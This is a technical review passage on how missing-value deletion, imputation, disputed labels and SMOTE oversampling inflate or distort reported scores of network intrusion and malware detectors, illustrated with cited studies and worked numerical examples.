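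Missing values can predict the label only because of how researchers assembled the data. Suppose they take benign records from a company's sensors, which log the name of the program behind each connection, and attack records from a laboratory tool that leaves this field blank. A detector can then label every record correctly by checking whether the field is blank. A random split will not expose the problem, because the test set has the same flaw. On the company's network, every record has the field filled in, so the detector finds no attacks. To check for this, researchers can train a second model only on which fields are blank. If it does better than guessing, they need to find out why before trusting the main detector's score.

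Blanks that carry a real signal can also mislead a model if their meaning changes. Hanad and colleagues tested this by hiding checks from their finished model. They kept only the checks that apply most often and marked the rest as not applicable, so a check that had not been made was treated as something the organisation did not have. With 22 checks left, 2.3% of the predictions moved by more than two points. With 18 left, 69% did, and the predicted scores rose by 4.5 points on average. With ten left, they rose by 20 points. The missing evidence made unchanged organisations look safer. A detector that has learned that a blank field is normal for harmless traffic could be misled in the same way by a sensor outage.

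### What deletion leaves

Deleting incomplete records can discard much of a dataset even when few values are missing. If each of d features is missing independently with probability p, a record is complete with probability (1 − p)^d. CIC-IDS2017 has 78 features, so if 1% of the values in each were missing, only 46% of the records would be complete. When values are missing completely at random, deletion mainly wastes data, but under the other mechanisms it also changes which kinds of records remain.

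Esnaashari and Moradi (2025), in *Predicting Vulnerability to Malware Using Machine Learning Models*, used a public Microsoft dataset of 8,921,483 Windows machines to predict which ones had malware. They first removed columns that were mostly blank and those in which over 90% of machines had the same value. They then deleted every machine with a blank in any of the remaining 51 columns, which left 3,501,407 machines, or 39%. If blanks occurred independently across columns, a missing rate of just 1.8% in each column would produce this loss.

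Three of the removed columns were over 90% blank, so deleting incomplete machines first would have left fewer than a tenth of the machines. Another removed column, the type of internal battery, was mostly blank, presumably in part because desktop computers have no internal battery. Deleting incomplete machines with that column still in the table would have left mostly laptops.

The remaining machines are those that reported all 51 values. If a field depends on a particular component or Windows version, requiring a value for it would exclude every machine without that component or version, and those machines may well have a different risk of infection. Esnaashari and Moradi describe the remaining data as balanced because 51.2% of the machines had malware, but that does not show that these machines resemble the deleted ones. They deleted the records because their computing power was limited.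 A random sample of 3.5 million machines would have reduced the computation as much without favouring complete records, though they would then have needed another way to handle missing values.

A simple formula shows what the deletion could hide. If researchers delete a share d of the records, the accuracy on all records is:

accuracy = (1 − d) × accuracy on kept records + d × accuracy on deleted records

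Esnaashari and Moradi's best models reached a test accuracy of about 64.5%. Because 61% of the machines were deleted, accuracy on the full population could be anywhere from 25% to 86%, depending on how the models would do on the deleted machines. Neither extreme is likely, but only a test on incomplete records can narrow the range. The models as trained also could not classify the 5.4 million incomplete machines unless someone filled in the missing values, for instance with the methods in the next section.

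Deleting a tiny share of a dataset's records can remove a large share of one class. BoT-IoT contains about 74 million records of traffic from connected devices, nearly all of them attacks. In *An accurate IoT Intrusion Detection Framework using Apache Spark*, Abushwereb and Al-kasassbeh (2022) report discarding 2,833 incomplete records from it, though their counts by class, 471 benign and 2,332 attack records, add up to 2,803.

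The deletion removed a tiny share of the whole dataset but a much larger share of its benign records. One of the study's tests used 2,761 benign records. If that was the 30% test share of all the complete benign records, the dataset had about 9,700 before cleaning, and the deletion removed about 5% of them. It removed only 0.003% of the attacks.

Discarding these records could affect the false-positive rate. In that test, a random forest flagged 41 of the 2,761 benign records, or 1.5%. The test set would also have included about 141 of the discarded benign records, and if the forest had flagged all of them, its false-positive rate would have been 6.3%. The true rate is probably between the two. The study's F1 of 99.6% applies only to traffic with complete records.

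### Missing and disputed labels

Labels can be missing for the same three reasons as other values. Sportisse and colleagues illustrate this with medical data. If doctors skip poor-quality scans, the labels are missing at random, because the quality is visible in the scan. If doctors label sick patients first, the labels are missing not at random. A model's average error on the labelled cases is an unbiased estimate for the whole population only when labels are missing completely at random.

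Security teams often label only the records that raised an alarm. For the detector with 40 true positives and 10 missed attacks, analysts would review its 59 alarms and label 40 attacks and 19 benign flows. Nobody would review the 10 missed attacks, so recall measured on the labelled data would be 100% instead of 80%. A new detector tested on the same labels would be judged only on attacks that the old one had found.

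Sometimes a label is missing because the row is not a real record. One version of CIC-IDS2017 has 288,602 extra rows without labels. Pekar and Jozsa excluded them and were left with 2,830,743 flows, the same total as in the version that Ahmim and colleagues used. The extra rows are therefore probably artifacts of how the files were made, and deleting them should not affect any score.

Malware researchers commonly take their labels from antivirus engines and often leave out files on which the engines disagree. This keeps doubtful labels out of the data, but it probably also removes the files that are hard to classify, such as new malware that few engines recognise or harmless programs that behave like malware.

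Suppose a collection has 1,000 malicious files, 300 of them disputed, and 10,000 benign files, 200 of them disputed. A detector does much better on the files that the engines agree on:

| | Agreed files | Disputed files | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98% | 60% | 86.6% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Precision if 1 file in 1,000 is malicious | 50% | – | 15% |

A researcher who leaves out the disputed files would report the results in the first column. The precision in the last column assumes that disputed files are as common in use as in the collection. These numbers are invented, and the real effect depends on how many files are disputed and how much harder they are to classify. Because almost all files in use are benign, a small number of disputed benign files can matter more than a large number of disputed malicious ones.

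Reweighting does not fix this. Sportisse and colleagues correct for uneven labelling by giving labelled examples more weight, so if only a third of a class has labels, each labelled member counts three times. The method assumes that the labelled members resemble the unlabelled ones, but agreed and disputed files differ by construction. Researchers cannot learn how the detector handles hard malware by tripling the weight of easy malware. They need labels for at least some disputed files, for example from an analyst who examines a random sample of them.

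Network data have a similar problem when identical flows have different labels. If 60 of 100 identical flows are benign and 40 are attacks, no detector that sees only their features can label more than 60 correctly. Deleting such flows raises the highest score any detector can reach without improving any detector. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which uses a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, deletes all of them, along with exact duplicates, before every split. Together the two steps removed 384,774 flows, 18% of those left after incomplete rows were deleted.

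Whether that is misleading depends on where the conflict comes from. Some of it comes from connections that CICFlowMeter split wrongly in the original CIC-IDS2017. Rosay and colleagues found that the leftover fragments look much the same in benign and malicious traffic, and that some from attacks have benign labels. Deleting them removes errors that better software would not produce. But if an attack looks like normal traffic in every measured feature, the conflict is a limit of flow-based detection, and operators will encounter it in deployment.

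Studies also differ in how they treat attack flows that carried no payload, which the corrected dataset marks as "Attempted". *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* follows the recommendation of the dataset's makers and counts them as benign, while Pekar and Jozsa leave them out. Flagging one of these flows is a false alarm only in the first study, so the two studies' false-positive rates cover different traffic.

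## What filling in missing values does to a detector

Unlike deletion, imputation keeps every record, but the detector learns from the estimates as if they were measurements. The estimates can lower its score by weakening a real signal in a feature, or raise it by adding a signal that will not exist when the detector is in use.

### How the methods work

Suppose a sensor counted the packets in five flows but lost one of the byte counts:

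| Flow | Packets | Kilobytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 |
| 3 | 30 | 28 |
| 4 | 100 | 102 |
| 5 | 70 | missing |

Mean filling uses the average of the recorded values, which is 40. Median filling uses the middle value, 25, so one huge transfer has little effect on it. Neither method uses flow 5's packet count of 70. For a categorical field such as the protocol, researchers often fill in the most common value. *A Multi-Objective AutoML-based Efficient Intrusion Detection System for EV Charging Networks* (2026) still uses these simple methods, filling gaps in its traffic data with averages and the most common categories.

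Some researchers replace missing values with zeros, as *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) does for three features of UNSW-NB15 that are blank for some protocols. Zero is correct for a count, such as the number of FTP commands in a flow that does not use FTP, but it can mislead for other features, as it does for undefined flow rates.

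Nearest-neighbour filling finds the records most similar to the incomplete one and fills the gap with the average of their values. With two neighbours, flow 5 is closest to flows 4 and 3, so it gets (102 + 28) / 2 = 65. Real tables have many columns, and researchers first put them on the same scale. Otherwise the column with the largest numbers would determine which records count as similar.

Regression filling fits a line that predicts kilobytes from packets, which gives 71 for flow 5. Iterative regression extends this to tables with gaps in many columns:

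1. Fill every gap with its column's average.
2. Take one incomplete column and fit a regression that predicts it from all the others, using only the rows where that column has a recorded value. Replace the column's filled values with the predictions.
3. Do the same for each of the other incomplete columns.
4. Repeat the whole round several times, because each column's predictions depend on the filled values in the others.

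MissForest, a popular variant, uses random forests instead of linear regressions.

All of these methods produce one value per gap and treat it as certain. Multiple imputation adds a random error of realistic size to each predicted value and repeats this to make several completed tables. Flow 5 might get 69 in one table and 74 in another. The best-known version is MICE, which combines iterative regression with these random draws. In *Classification of datasets with imputed missing values*, Shadbahr, Roberts and colleagues (2022) classified the records in each completed table separately and pooled the predictions. If the predictions differ widely between tables, the result depends on the imputed values.

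Researchers can combine any of these methods with a missingness indicator, an extra column that marks which values are estimates.

### How filling changes a feature

The effect of mean filling has a simple formula if the values are missing completely at random. Let X be a feature with mean μ and variance σ², and let m be the share of missing values. Let R be 1 if a value is present and 0 if it is missing. In a large dataset, the average of the recorded values is close to μ, so the filled feature is

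X′ = μ + R(X − μ)

The filled values contribute nothing to the variance, because they all equal the mean. Only the share 1 − m of recorded values contributes:

variance of X′ = (1 − m)σ²

The covariance of X′ with a complete variable Y shrinks by the same factor, because the filled records contribute nothing to it either. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of X′ is only √(1 − m) times the original. One factor of √(1 − m) therefore remains:

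correlation of X′ and Y = √(1 − m) × correlation of X and Y

When 40% of X's values are missing and researchers fill them with the mean, the variance of X falls to 60% of its true size and its correlation with Y falls to 77%, so a true correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.39. If Y is also missing 40% of its values, independently of X, and researchers fill those with Y's mean, the correlation falls to 0.30.

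Regression filling has the opposite effect on the correlation. If researchers predict the missing values of X from Y, all the filled values lie exactly on the regression line. The covariance stays the same, but the variance falls to σ²(1 − m(1 − ρ²)), where ρ is the true correlation. The new correlation is therefore ρ / √(1 − m(1 − ρ²)), which is larger than ρ. Adding a random error to each prediction, as multiple imputation does, restores both quantities. With 40% missing and a true correlation of 0.50, the results are:

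| Method | Variance, as a share of the true one | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 100% | 0.50 |
| Mean filling | 60% | 0.39 |
| Regression filling | 70% | 0.60 |
| Regression filling with random error | 100% | 0.50 |

Regression filling is most dangerous when Y is the label, because it then strengthens the relationship that the detector is supposed to find.

### Filling with the class average

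The simplest way to use the label is to fill each gap with the average of its class. Some researchers might consider this more precise than an overall average, since attacks and benign flows differ. In the following table, the duration of a flow says almost nothing about whether it is an attack:

| Flow | Label | Recorded duration (s) | Filled with overall average | Filled with class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
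| 1 | Benign | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Benign | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | Benign | missing | 4.5 | 4 |
| 4 | Benign | missing | 4.5 | 4 |
| 5 | Attack | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | Attack | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | Attack | missing | 4.5 | 5 |
| 8 | Attack | missing | 4.5 | 5 |

If missing durations are filled with each class's average, a decision tree can learn that a duration of exactly 4 seconds means benign and exactly 5 seconds means attack. This rule labels every filled record correctly. It works even when the averages are close, because a tree can separate 4.01 from 4.02 just as well.

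In a large, balanced dataset where a useless feature has 40% of its values missing, a detector trained on values filled with class averages would label the filled records correctly and guess on the rest. If the researchers filled the test set in the same way, its accuracy would be 40% + 60%/2 = 70%. The labels of live traffic are unknown, so nobody can choose the right class average, and accuracy falls to 50%. Nearest-neighbour and iterative imputation can cause the same leak if researchers leave the label column in the table they impute.

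### Filling in the labels themselves

Researchers sometimes fill in missing labels too. Rostami, Kleszcz and colleagues (2020) did this in *A Machine Learning Approach to Dataset Imputation for Software Vulnerabilities*. They used a table from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, of 27,471 software vulnerabilities published in 2018 and 2019. The labels are the attack tactics that a vulnerability allows, such as "Persistence" (staying on a machine after breaking in). They come from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK had 12 tactics at the time, and one vulnerability can have several. The labels were missing for 19,404 vulnerabilities, or 71%.

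Rostami and colleagues trained 12 small neural networks, each of which answers yes or no for one tactic. The only input was the vulnerability's entry in CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of common attack patterns, encoded as one true or false value per pattern. Of the 8,067 vulnerabilities with known tactics, they used 6,500 for training, 700 for validation and 867 for testing. Five networks reached 99.88% accuracy on the test set and the other seven reached 100%. They then used the networks to fill in all the blanks.

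An accuracy of 99.88% on 867 rows means one error. Three of the 12 tactics never occur in the labelled data, so a network that always answers "no" scores 100% on each of them. That leaves four tactics with a meaningful 100%. Rare tactics have a milder form of the same problem, since always answering "no" scores 99.88% on a tactic that applies to only one test row. Rostami and colleagues do not report recall for each tactic, which would show whether this happened.

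The high scores on the common tactics probably show that the networks relearned a lookup table. Three of the four researchers also worked on the ENISA report behind the dataset, *State of Vulnerabilities 2018/2019* (Katos, Rostami and colleagues, 2019), which lists tools for mapping vulnerabilities to ATT&CK among its sources. If such a tool assigned tactics by looking up attack patterns, any model could recover its rules from a few thousand examples. Training needed only five passes through the data, which Rostami and colleagues themselves take as a sign of a prominent pattern in how attack patterns map to tactics.

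This explanation would also account for the blanks. A vulnerability would have no tactic because the lookup table did not cover its attack patterns, or because it had no attack pattern. In that case, the 867 test rows would contain only patterns that the table covers, while the 19,404 filled rows would contain mostly patterns that it does not. The test would then measure the networks on different kinds of vulnerabilities from those in the filled rows.

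Part of the problem does not depend on this explanation. The CAPEC column is only 77% complete, so about 6,300 vulnerabilities have no attack pattern. The researchers' encoding gives each of these a row of only false values, so any network must give them all the same answer. If they all lack a tactic, they make up a third of the filled rows.

The completed column contains 29% original labels and 71% predictions that nobody checked. Filling in the missing labels also made "Persistence" and "Privilege Escalation" about as common as "Defence Evasion", which was by far the most common tactic in the original labels. Rostami and colleagues consider this plausible because the three tactics often occur together, but it could equally have happened because the networks made the same predictions for thousands of unfamiliar rows.

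The researchers also note that assigning an action to a tactic is partly subjective, that some attack techniques belong to as many as four tactics, and that the networks lack the context an analyst would use. They acknowledge that the dataset's sources contradict one another and that accuracy may be irrelevant if nobody knows which source is correct.

A later study, *Automated Mapping of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures to MITRE ATT&CK Tactics* (2024), suggests that tactics are harder to predict without such a shortcut. It uses about 8,000 of the original ENISA labels and nearly 2,000 others to predict tactics from each vulnerability's written description. Its best models reached an F1 of about 78%, which is not directly comparable with 99.88% accuracy because the metric, the input and the set of tactics all differ.

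Two checks would have given a better estimate. The researchers could have kept whole attack patterns out of the training set, so that the test rows contained patterns absent from training. They could also have asked analysts to label a random sample of the filled rows. If the networks were right on 80% of 300 such rows, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points. Without such checks, a model that scores well on the completed dataset may only be good at imitating the 12 networks.

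### Tests with randomly deleted values

Researchers need the true values to measure how good an imputation method is, so they usually take a complete dataset, delete some values and fill them in again. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* describes NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 as already cleaned of missing values, although UNSW-NB15 still has the protocol-related gaps mentioned above.

Haug and Velarde (2025), in *Performance of Machine Learning Classifiers for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Security Applications*, compared three ways of filling in missing values on two datasets. One was a part of KDD99 with 311,029 records, and the other had 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. They deleted 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the values at random and filled the gaps with the mean, the median or iterative regression. Their detector was XGBoost, which builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors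 of the earlier ones. They found no significant difference between the three methods on either dataset (p > 0.05).

This result is weaker than it sounds. Haug and Velarde report ten runs per method but a sample size of five for the significance test, which they do not name. If it was the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common choice for such comparisons, five pairs of results cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, however large the difference. They also write in their discussion that iterative regression did better than the other two methods on the card data when 10% or 20% of values were missing.

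Iterative regression was also unlikely to do better on these datasets. The publishers of the card data replaced 28 of its 29 features with principal components, which are uncorrelated by design. A linear regression can therefore learn almost nothing about one component from the others, and its predictions will be close to the mean. KDD99, by contrast, has so many near-duplicates and overlapping features that a detector can probably do without half of the values.

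Haug and Velarde show that the running time of iterative regression grows with the fourth power of the number of features when there are more records than features, so doubling the features multiplies the time by 16. They advise against it for large datasets. They did not test XGBoost without filling, although it can handle blanks itself. At each branch of a tree, it sends records with a blank to whichever side gives the smaller error.

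Values deleted at random are the easiest kind of gap to handle, because whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the record. Suppose instead that a sensor's byte counter fails on transfers above 100 megabytes. Of 1,000 flows, 990 carry about 1 megabyte each and ten are data thefts of about 500 megabytes. The thefts' byte counts are blank, and mean filling sets each to about 1 megabyte, so they look like ordinary flows. Nearest-neighbour filling can't give any of them more than 100 megabytes, because no recorded flow is larger. Regression might do better if the packet counts are intact, and an indicator column marking the missing values would expose the thefts. If a researcher had instead deleted 1% of the byte counts at random, there would be a 90% chance that all ten thefts kept theirs.

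Most research on imputation has this weakness. *MVIAnalyzer* (Restat, Tejkl and Störl, 2025) cites a review of 111 publications, of which about half considered only values missing completely at random and only a few considered gaps that depend on the missing value itself. In security, *A novel approach for handling missing data to enhance network intrusion detection* (2025) also removes values at random, from NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, then fills the gaps with a neural network and boosted trees. It reports "accuracy improvements ranging from 0.95 to 0.97" over simpler methods. These figures are probably the accuracies themselves, since an improvement of 95 points is almost impossible, so the size of the gain is unclear.

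### Whether better filling gives better predictions

Haug and Velarde's finding that the filling method matters little agrees with larger studies outside security. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, deleted 20% or 50% of the values at random in 19 datasets, each with a number to predict. They combined four filling methods with three prediction models and measured both steps with R², the share of variation that the estimates explain. Raising the R² of the filled values typically raised the R² of the predictions by a tenth as much or less. With XGBoost, the strongest model, the predictions gained at most about 0.025 times as much. Raising the R² of the filled values by 0.3, roughly the difference between the worst method and the best, would raise the R² of XGBoost's predictions by at most about 0.0075.

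Adding an indicator column generally helped, even though the blanks were random and unrelated to the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux think this is because the best prediction rule for a real value differs from the best rule for an estimate, and the indicator lets the model switch between them. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the indicator so that it still showed how many values were missing but not which ones.

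They also tested gaps that became more likely as the value grew. Better filling helped even less here and, without an indicator, made the predictions of two of the three models slightly worse on average. Mean filling did well, probably because a value exactly equal to the mean shows the model that the original was missing. More sophisticated estimates look like real measurements and hide this information.

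Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter*, found a similarly weak link between the accuracy of the filled values and the accuracy of the classifier. They took 98 complete datasets, 14 of them from computing or security, and removed 10% to 80% of the values in six ways. The rank correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.16 to 0.32. Mean filling was among the best methods overall.

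They also tested what happens when the gaps in the test set differ from those in the training set. The table gives each method's accuracy as a share of the accuracy on complete data. Their own joint method trains the imputation and the classifier together.

| Method | Same kind and rate of gaps | Different rate | Different cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.890 | 0.704 | 0.718 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.888 | 0.704 | 0.722 |
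| MissForest | 0.859 | 0.692 | 0.702 |
| Joint method | 0.893 | 0.818 | 0.838 |

The last two columns cover only 36 of the datasets and a different range of missing rates, so the mismatch may not explain the whole drop. The joint method did slightly worse than the best simple method when the test set had fewer gaps than the training set, or only slightly more. Its large gains came when the test set had many more gaps, or when the gaps in the test set depended on the missing values.

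For a detector, the difference between the columns may matter more than that between the rows. A random split gives the training and test sets the same kind of gaps, so the reported score corresponds to the first column. If a sensor fails or a flood attack overloads it, the detector has to work with many more gaps than it had in training. Shadbahr and colleagues also found, using three medical datasets and a simulated one, that the share of missing values in the test set affected performance more than the filling method did.

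They also warn that a classifier can score well on badly filled data while the explanations of its decisions are wrong. In their simulated dataset, all 25 features were equally important and should have influenced the predictions symmetrically. For random forests, the influence of 21 of the 25 features was more lopsided after mean filling than after MICE. Analysts who use a detector's explanations to decide whether an alarm is real could be misled, even if the detector's reported score is correct.

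The usual measure of filling quality, the squared error between the filled and true values, contributes to this. It is smallest when every gap gets its expected value, but a column filled this way varies too little, as the table of variances above shows. In the simulated dataset, MICE had the worst squared error but reproduced the overall distribution of the data best.

Sometimes the filled values do not matter. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that depends only on the training records near it. *Learning Over Dirty Data with Minimal Repairs* (Zhen, Prayoga and colleagues, 2026) proves that an incomplete record needs filling only if some possible value would make it one of these records. Trying the smallest and largest possible values of each gap is enough to check this. Finding all such records exactly is computationally hard, so the paper uses approximations.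 In its experiments, filling only the selected records gave the same or almost the same accuracy as filling all of them. As a rough check on any detector, researchers can fill the gaps with extreme values. If the results barely change, the choice of filling method is not important.

### Filling gaps in time with later readings

Industrial equipment produces a series of readings, so researchers can fill a gap from the readings on either side of it. Duque Anton, Sinha and Schotten (2019), in *Anomaly-based Intrusion Detection in Industrial Data with SVM and Random Forests*, did this for a simulated gas pipeline by interpolating each feature over time. The dataset covers four days and has 274,627 packets, of which 21.9% are attacks. The pipeline uses Modbus, an industrial protocol whose packets carry only the values that a device requests, and 40% of the dataset's values are missing. After interpolation,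 random forests reached 99.84% accuracy and a support vector machine 92.5%.

Interpolation fills in a missing value using the readings before and after it. Suppose the pressure rises from 10 to 30 in the ten seconds between two readings because an attacker has opened a valve. Interpolation gives a packet halfway between the readings a pressure of 20. A live detector classifying this packet on arrival would have only the reading of 10. The filled value therefore reflects the attack before the sensor has measured its effect. The detector could wait for the next reading, but this would delay its alarm.

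Duque Anton and colleagues do not discuss this difference, and its effect on their score is unknown. It may be small if the devices request most values every few seconds. The researchers conclude that interpolation did not reduce their models' accuracy, but they report no results for another way of handling the gaps. A direct test would replace interpolation with the last known reading, perhaps with an extra column for that reading's age, and compare the scores. If the researchers shuffled the packets before dividing them 80/20, some interpolated values in the training set could also have been calculated from readings in test packets, a leak that a later section covers.

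They also describe the blank values as missing completely at random, because the gaps do not concentrate in one feature or one type of attack. This seems doubtful, since under the protocol a packet that reports the pressure does not need to include the pump settings, and the type of packet therefore largely determines which values are blank. Several attacks in the dataset consist of false commands or false responses, so their packets could have a typical pattern of blanks. Interpolation removes this pattern, whether or not it is a real sign of an attack.

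### When an attacker chooses the gaps

An attacker can also choose which values are missing from the training data. *Exploiting the Data Gap* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024) studies an adversary who can hide some values but cannot add or change records, for example because the data's owners sign each value cryptographically. The adversary tries to make an important feature look irrelevant.

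Suppose four attacks have the values 4, 6, 8 and 10 for some feature, and four benign records have 2, 4, 6 and 8. The averages are 7 and 5, so the feature helps tell the classes apart. The adversary hides the highest attack value and the lowest benign one. Both classes now have the recorded values 4, 6 and 8, with an average of 6. Mean filling puts a 6 in both gaps, which makes the classes identical in this feature. Hiding two values at random would, on average, only reduce the difference between the averages from 2 to about 1.5.

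Koyuncu and colleagues automated the choice of which values to hide. Their program simulates how the victim will fill in the missing values and train the model, then measures how far that model is from the one the adversary wants. It adjusts each value's probability of being hidden until the two models are close, while trying to hide as few values as possible.

In a demonstration with two features, hiding 8.4% of one feature's values was enough to make its effect statistically insignificant (p = 0.688). The model's accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 83.1%, so the change was hard to detect from accuracy alone. On four real datasets, the adversary usually hid between 4.5% and 18.1% of the target feature's values, but 40.2% in one case. The attack succeeded every time the adversary correctly guessed how the victim would handle the gaps, whether by deletion, mean filling or regression. Hiding the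 same number of values at random never worked. The attack was least effective against MICE, but still succeeded on two of the four datasets.

Existing defences against poisoned training data helped only sometimes. They score each record by how useful it is and discard the least useful ones. Discarding 30% of the records restored the target feature's significance on the housing data, but discarding even 50% failed to do so on the wine data.

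These experiments used linear and logistic regression on housing, wine, credit and diabetes data, and the adversary knew which kind of model the victim would train. A flexible detector such as a random forest might still learn from which values are missing. But in security data, unlike in those datasets, the people with a motive to hide values sometimes control the machines that record them.

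## What balancing the training data with SMOTE does

Balancing adds or deletes whole rows of a table, rather than filling single cells as imputation does, so that a detector trains on about as many attacks as benign records. Researchers do this because a model that minimises its overall error can ignore a class that makes up 0.1% of the data. Nitesh Chawla and colleagues published the best-known method, SMOTE, in 2002, and more than 34,000 works now cite it. SMOTE can make a detector look better than it is even when researchers apply it only to the training set and test on real records. Applying it before splitting the data into training and test sets adds a further error, which the next section covers.

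### How SMOTE makes a new attack

SMOTE picks an attack x_i from the training set, finds its five nearest neighbours among the other attacks, and picks one of them, x_j, at random. It then draws a random number λ between 0 and 1 and creates

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i)

The new record lies on the straight line between the two real ones. SMOTE repeats this until the attacks reach the number that the researcher wants. With λ = 0.5, two real attacks give this result:

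| Feature | Attack x_i | Attack x_j | New record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 13 | 11.5 |
| Kilobytes | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| Duration (seconds) | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Kilobytes per second | 4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Protocol number | 6 (TCP) | 17 (UDP) | 11.5 |

A connection can't have 11.5 packets, and 11.5 isn't a valid protocol number. Rounding the protocol number gives 12, which belongs to an obsolete Xerox protocol. If the table has separate yes/no columns for TCP and UDP, the synthetic flow is half TCP and half UDP. Its rate is also wrong, because 11 kilobytes in 3.5 seconds is 3.1 kilobytes per second, not 3.4.

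Interpolation preserves linear relations between features. If forward and backward packets add up to the total in both real flows, they also do so in the synthetic one. But interpolation can turn whole numbers into fractions, and it doesn't preserve relations in which one feature is a ratio or square of others. For example, CICFlowMeter reports both the standard deviation and the variance of packet lengths. Halfway between flows with standard deviations of 2 and 4, SMOTE gives a standard deviation of 3 and a variance of 10, although the variance should be 9.

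In *A detailed study of resampling algorithms for cyberattack classification in engineering applications*, Mogollón Gutiérrez et al. (2024) replaced the protocol, service and connection state in UNSW-NB15 with numbers and then applied plain SMOTE. Their synthetic flows can therefore have a protocol number that lies between those of two real protocols. The numbering also affects which attacks count as neighbours, since protocols with nearby numbers look similar. Mogollón Gutiérrez et al. do not report how many impossible flows this produced.

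A decision tree trained on SMOTE's synthetic flows can learn that a fractional packet count means an attack. This rule holds in the training set but is useless on a real network, where every packet count is a whole number. It does not raise the score on real test records, and it uses up branches that could have separated real attacks from benign traffic.

The 2002 paper also proposed SMOTE-NC, a version for mixed data that interpolates the numeric columns and fills each categorical column with the most common value among the neighbours. This prevents flows that are half TCP. However, each categorical column is filled separately, so a new record can still combine UDP with a connection state that only TCP has. Rounding the counts afterwards removes fractional packets but leaves the rates wrong unless the researcher recalculates them.

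### Where the new points fall

Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024) prove in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* that, for continuous features, SMOTE's points never leave the convex hull of the attacks, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. SMOTE therefore cannot produce an attack more extreme than those in the training set. It can still put points where there are no attacks. If one group of attacks sends very little data and another sends a great deal, SMOTE may place points on a line between them, which runs through ordinary traffic. SMOTE is most likely to connect two groups this way when one has fewer than six members, because some of a member's five nearest neighbours must then come from another group.

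Sakho and colleagues also show that the typical distance between a new point and the attack it started from is on the order of (K/n)^(1/d), where K is the number of neighbours, n the number of attacks and d the number of features. With two features and the usual K = 5, this distance is about 0.3 for 50 attacks and 0.01 for 50,000, as a fraction of the size of the region the attacks occupy. SMOTE therefore nearly copies the original attacks when there are many attacks and few features. In their experiments with random forests of fixed depth, it behaved much like plain copying.

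With few attacks and many features the neighbours are far apart, and the points differ from real attacks in another way. Suppose that x_j were a completely independent attack and σ² the variance of some feature. The variance of the new point would be

((1 − λ)² + λ²)σ²

which averages 2/3 σ² over all values of λ. The synthetic attacks have the right mean but a third less variance. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Blagus and Lusa that found the same pattern in high-dimensional data: SMOTE left the class means alone, reduced the variability and made the samples correlated.

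SMOTE's points also thin out towards the edge of the attack region, because a point at the edge can only come from two attacks that are both near it. Sakho and colleagues prove that the density of the points falls to zero there even if real attacks are common at the edge. A larger K makes the points more varied but widens the margin where they are sparse. This can matter a great deal for a detector, because attacks at the edge may be the ones that look most like benign traffic.

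Elreedy and Atiya, whose work Intharah and colleagues review, derived the exact distribution of the points SMOTE generates and found that it does not in general match that of the real rare class. Sakho and colleagues also found, compatibly, that the two distributions converge as the number of attacks grows. This happens because the generated points become near-copies of real attacks, and a researcher with thousands of varied attacks has little need for SMOTE.

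### The variants

Many methods, like Borderline-SMOTE, change part of SMOTE's rule. ADASYN creates more points around attacks that have more benign neighbours. Other methods run SMOTE and then delete records whose neighbours mostly belong to the other class. Sakho and colleagues draw new points from a Gaussian distribution around each attack and its neighbours, so some land outside the convex hull of those records.

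Variants of SMOTE usually outperform it in the papers that propose them. Intharah and colleagues compared 1,395 pairs of published scores, excluding ties, and the new method did better than SMOTE in 79% of them. Of 69 papers that proposed a method, 68 reported that it was the best overall. But in about half of the 71 studies whose evaluation the survey audited, the researchers used results on the evaluation data to choose the new method's settings or the amount of resampling.

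Intharah and colleagues then tested nine simple SMOTE variants under the same protocol, using random forests and gradient boosting (the family of methods that includes XGBoost). No variant's median ROC-AUC or PR-AUC differed from SMOTE's by more than 0.002. If a security paper reports that one variant beats another by several points, the gain is therefore more likely to come from the paper's settings or dataset than from a better way of generating synthetic attack samples.

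### Why balancing mostly moves the threshold

The earlier set of 1,000 flows has 50 attacks, or 19 benign flows per attack. Balancing this data for training multiplies the odds of an attack by 19 for every kind of flow. A flow with a true attack probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, has odds of 1 to 1 in the balanced data. A detector that learns these odds perfectly and raises an alarm at 0.5 therefore raises the same alarms as a detector trained on the original data with a threshold of 0.05. Balancing lowers the effective threshold but doesn't change which flows look more suspicious than others.

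Many papers would report this as a large improvement. The example detector had three threshold settings. The table adds the G-mean, a popular score for unbalanced data, which is the square root of recall × (1 − false-positive rate).

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | G-mean | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
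| Low | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

If the original data lead to the high threshold and balanced data to the low one, recall rises by 40 points and the G-mean by 19, but the same detector raises 95 false alarms instead of 2. ROC-AUC and PR-AUC would not change, because they cover all thresholds.

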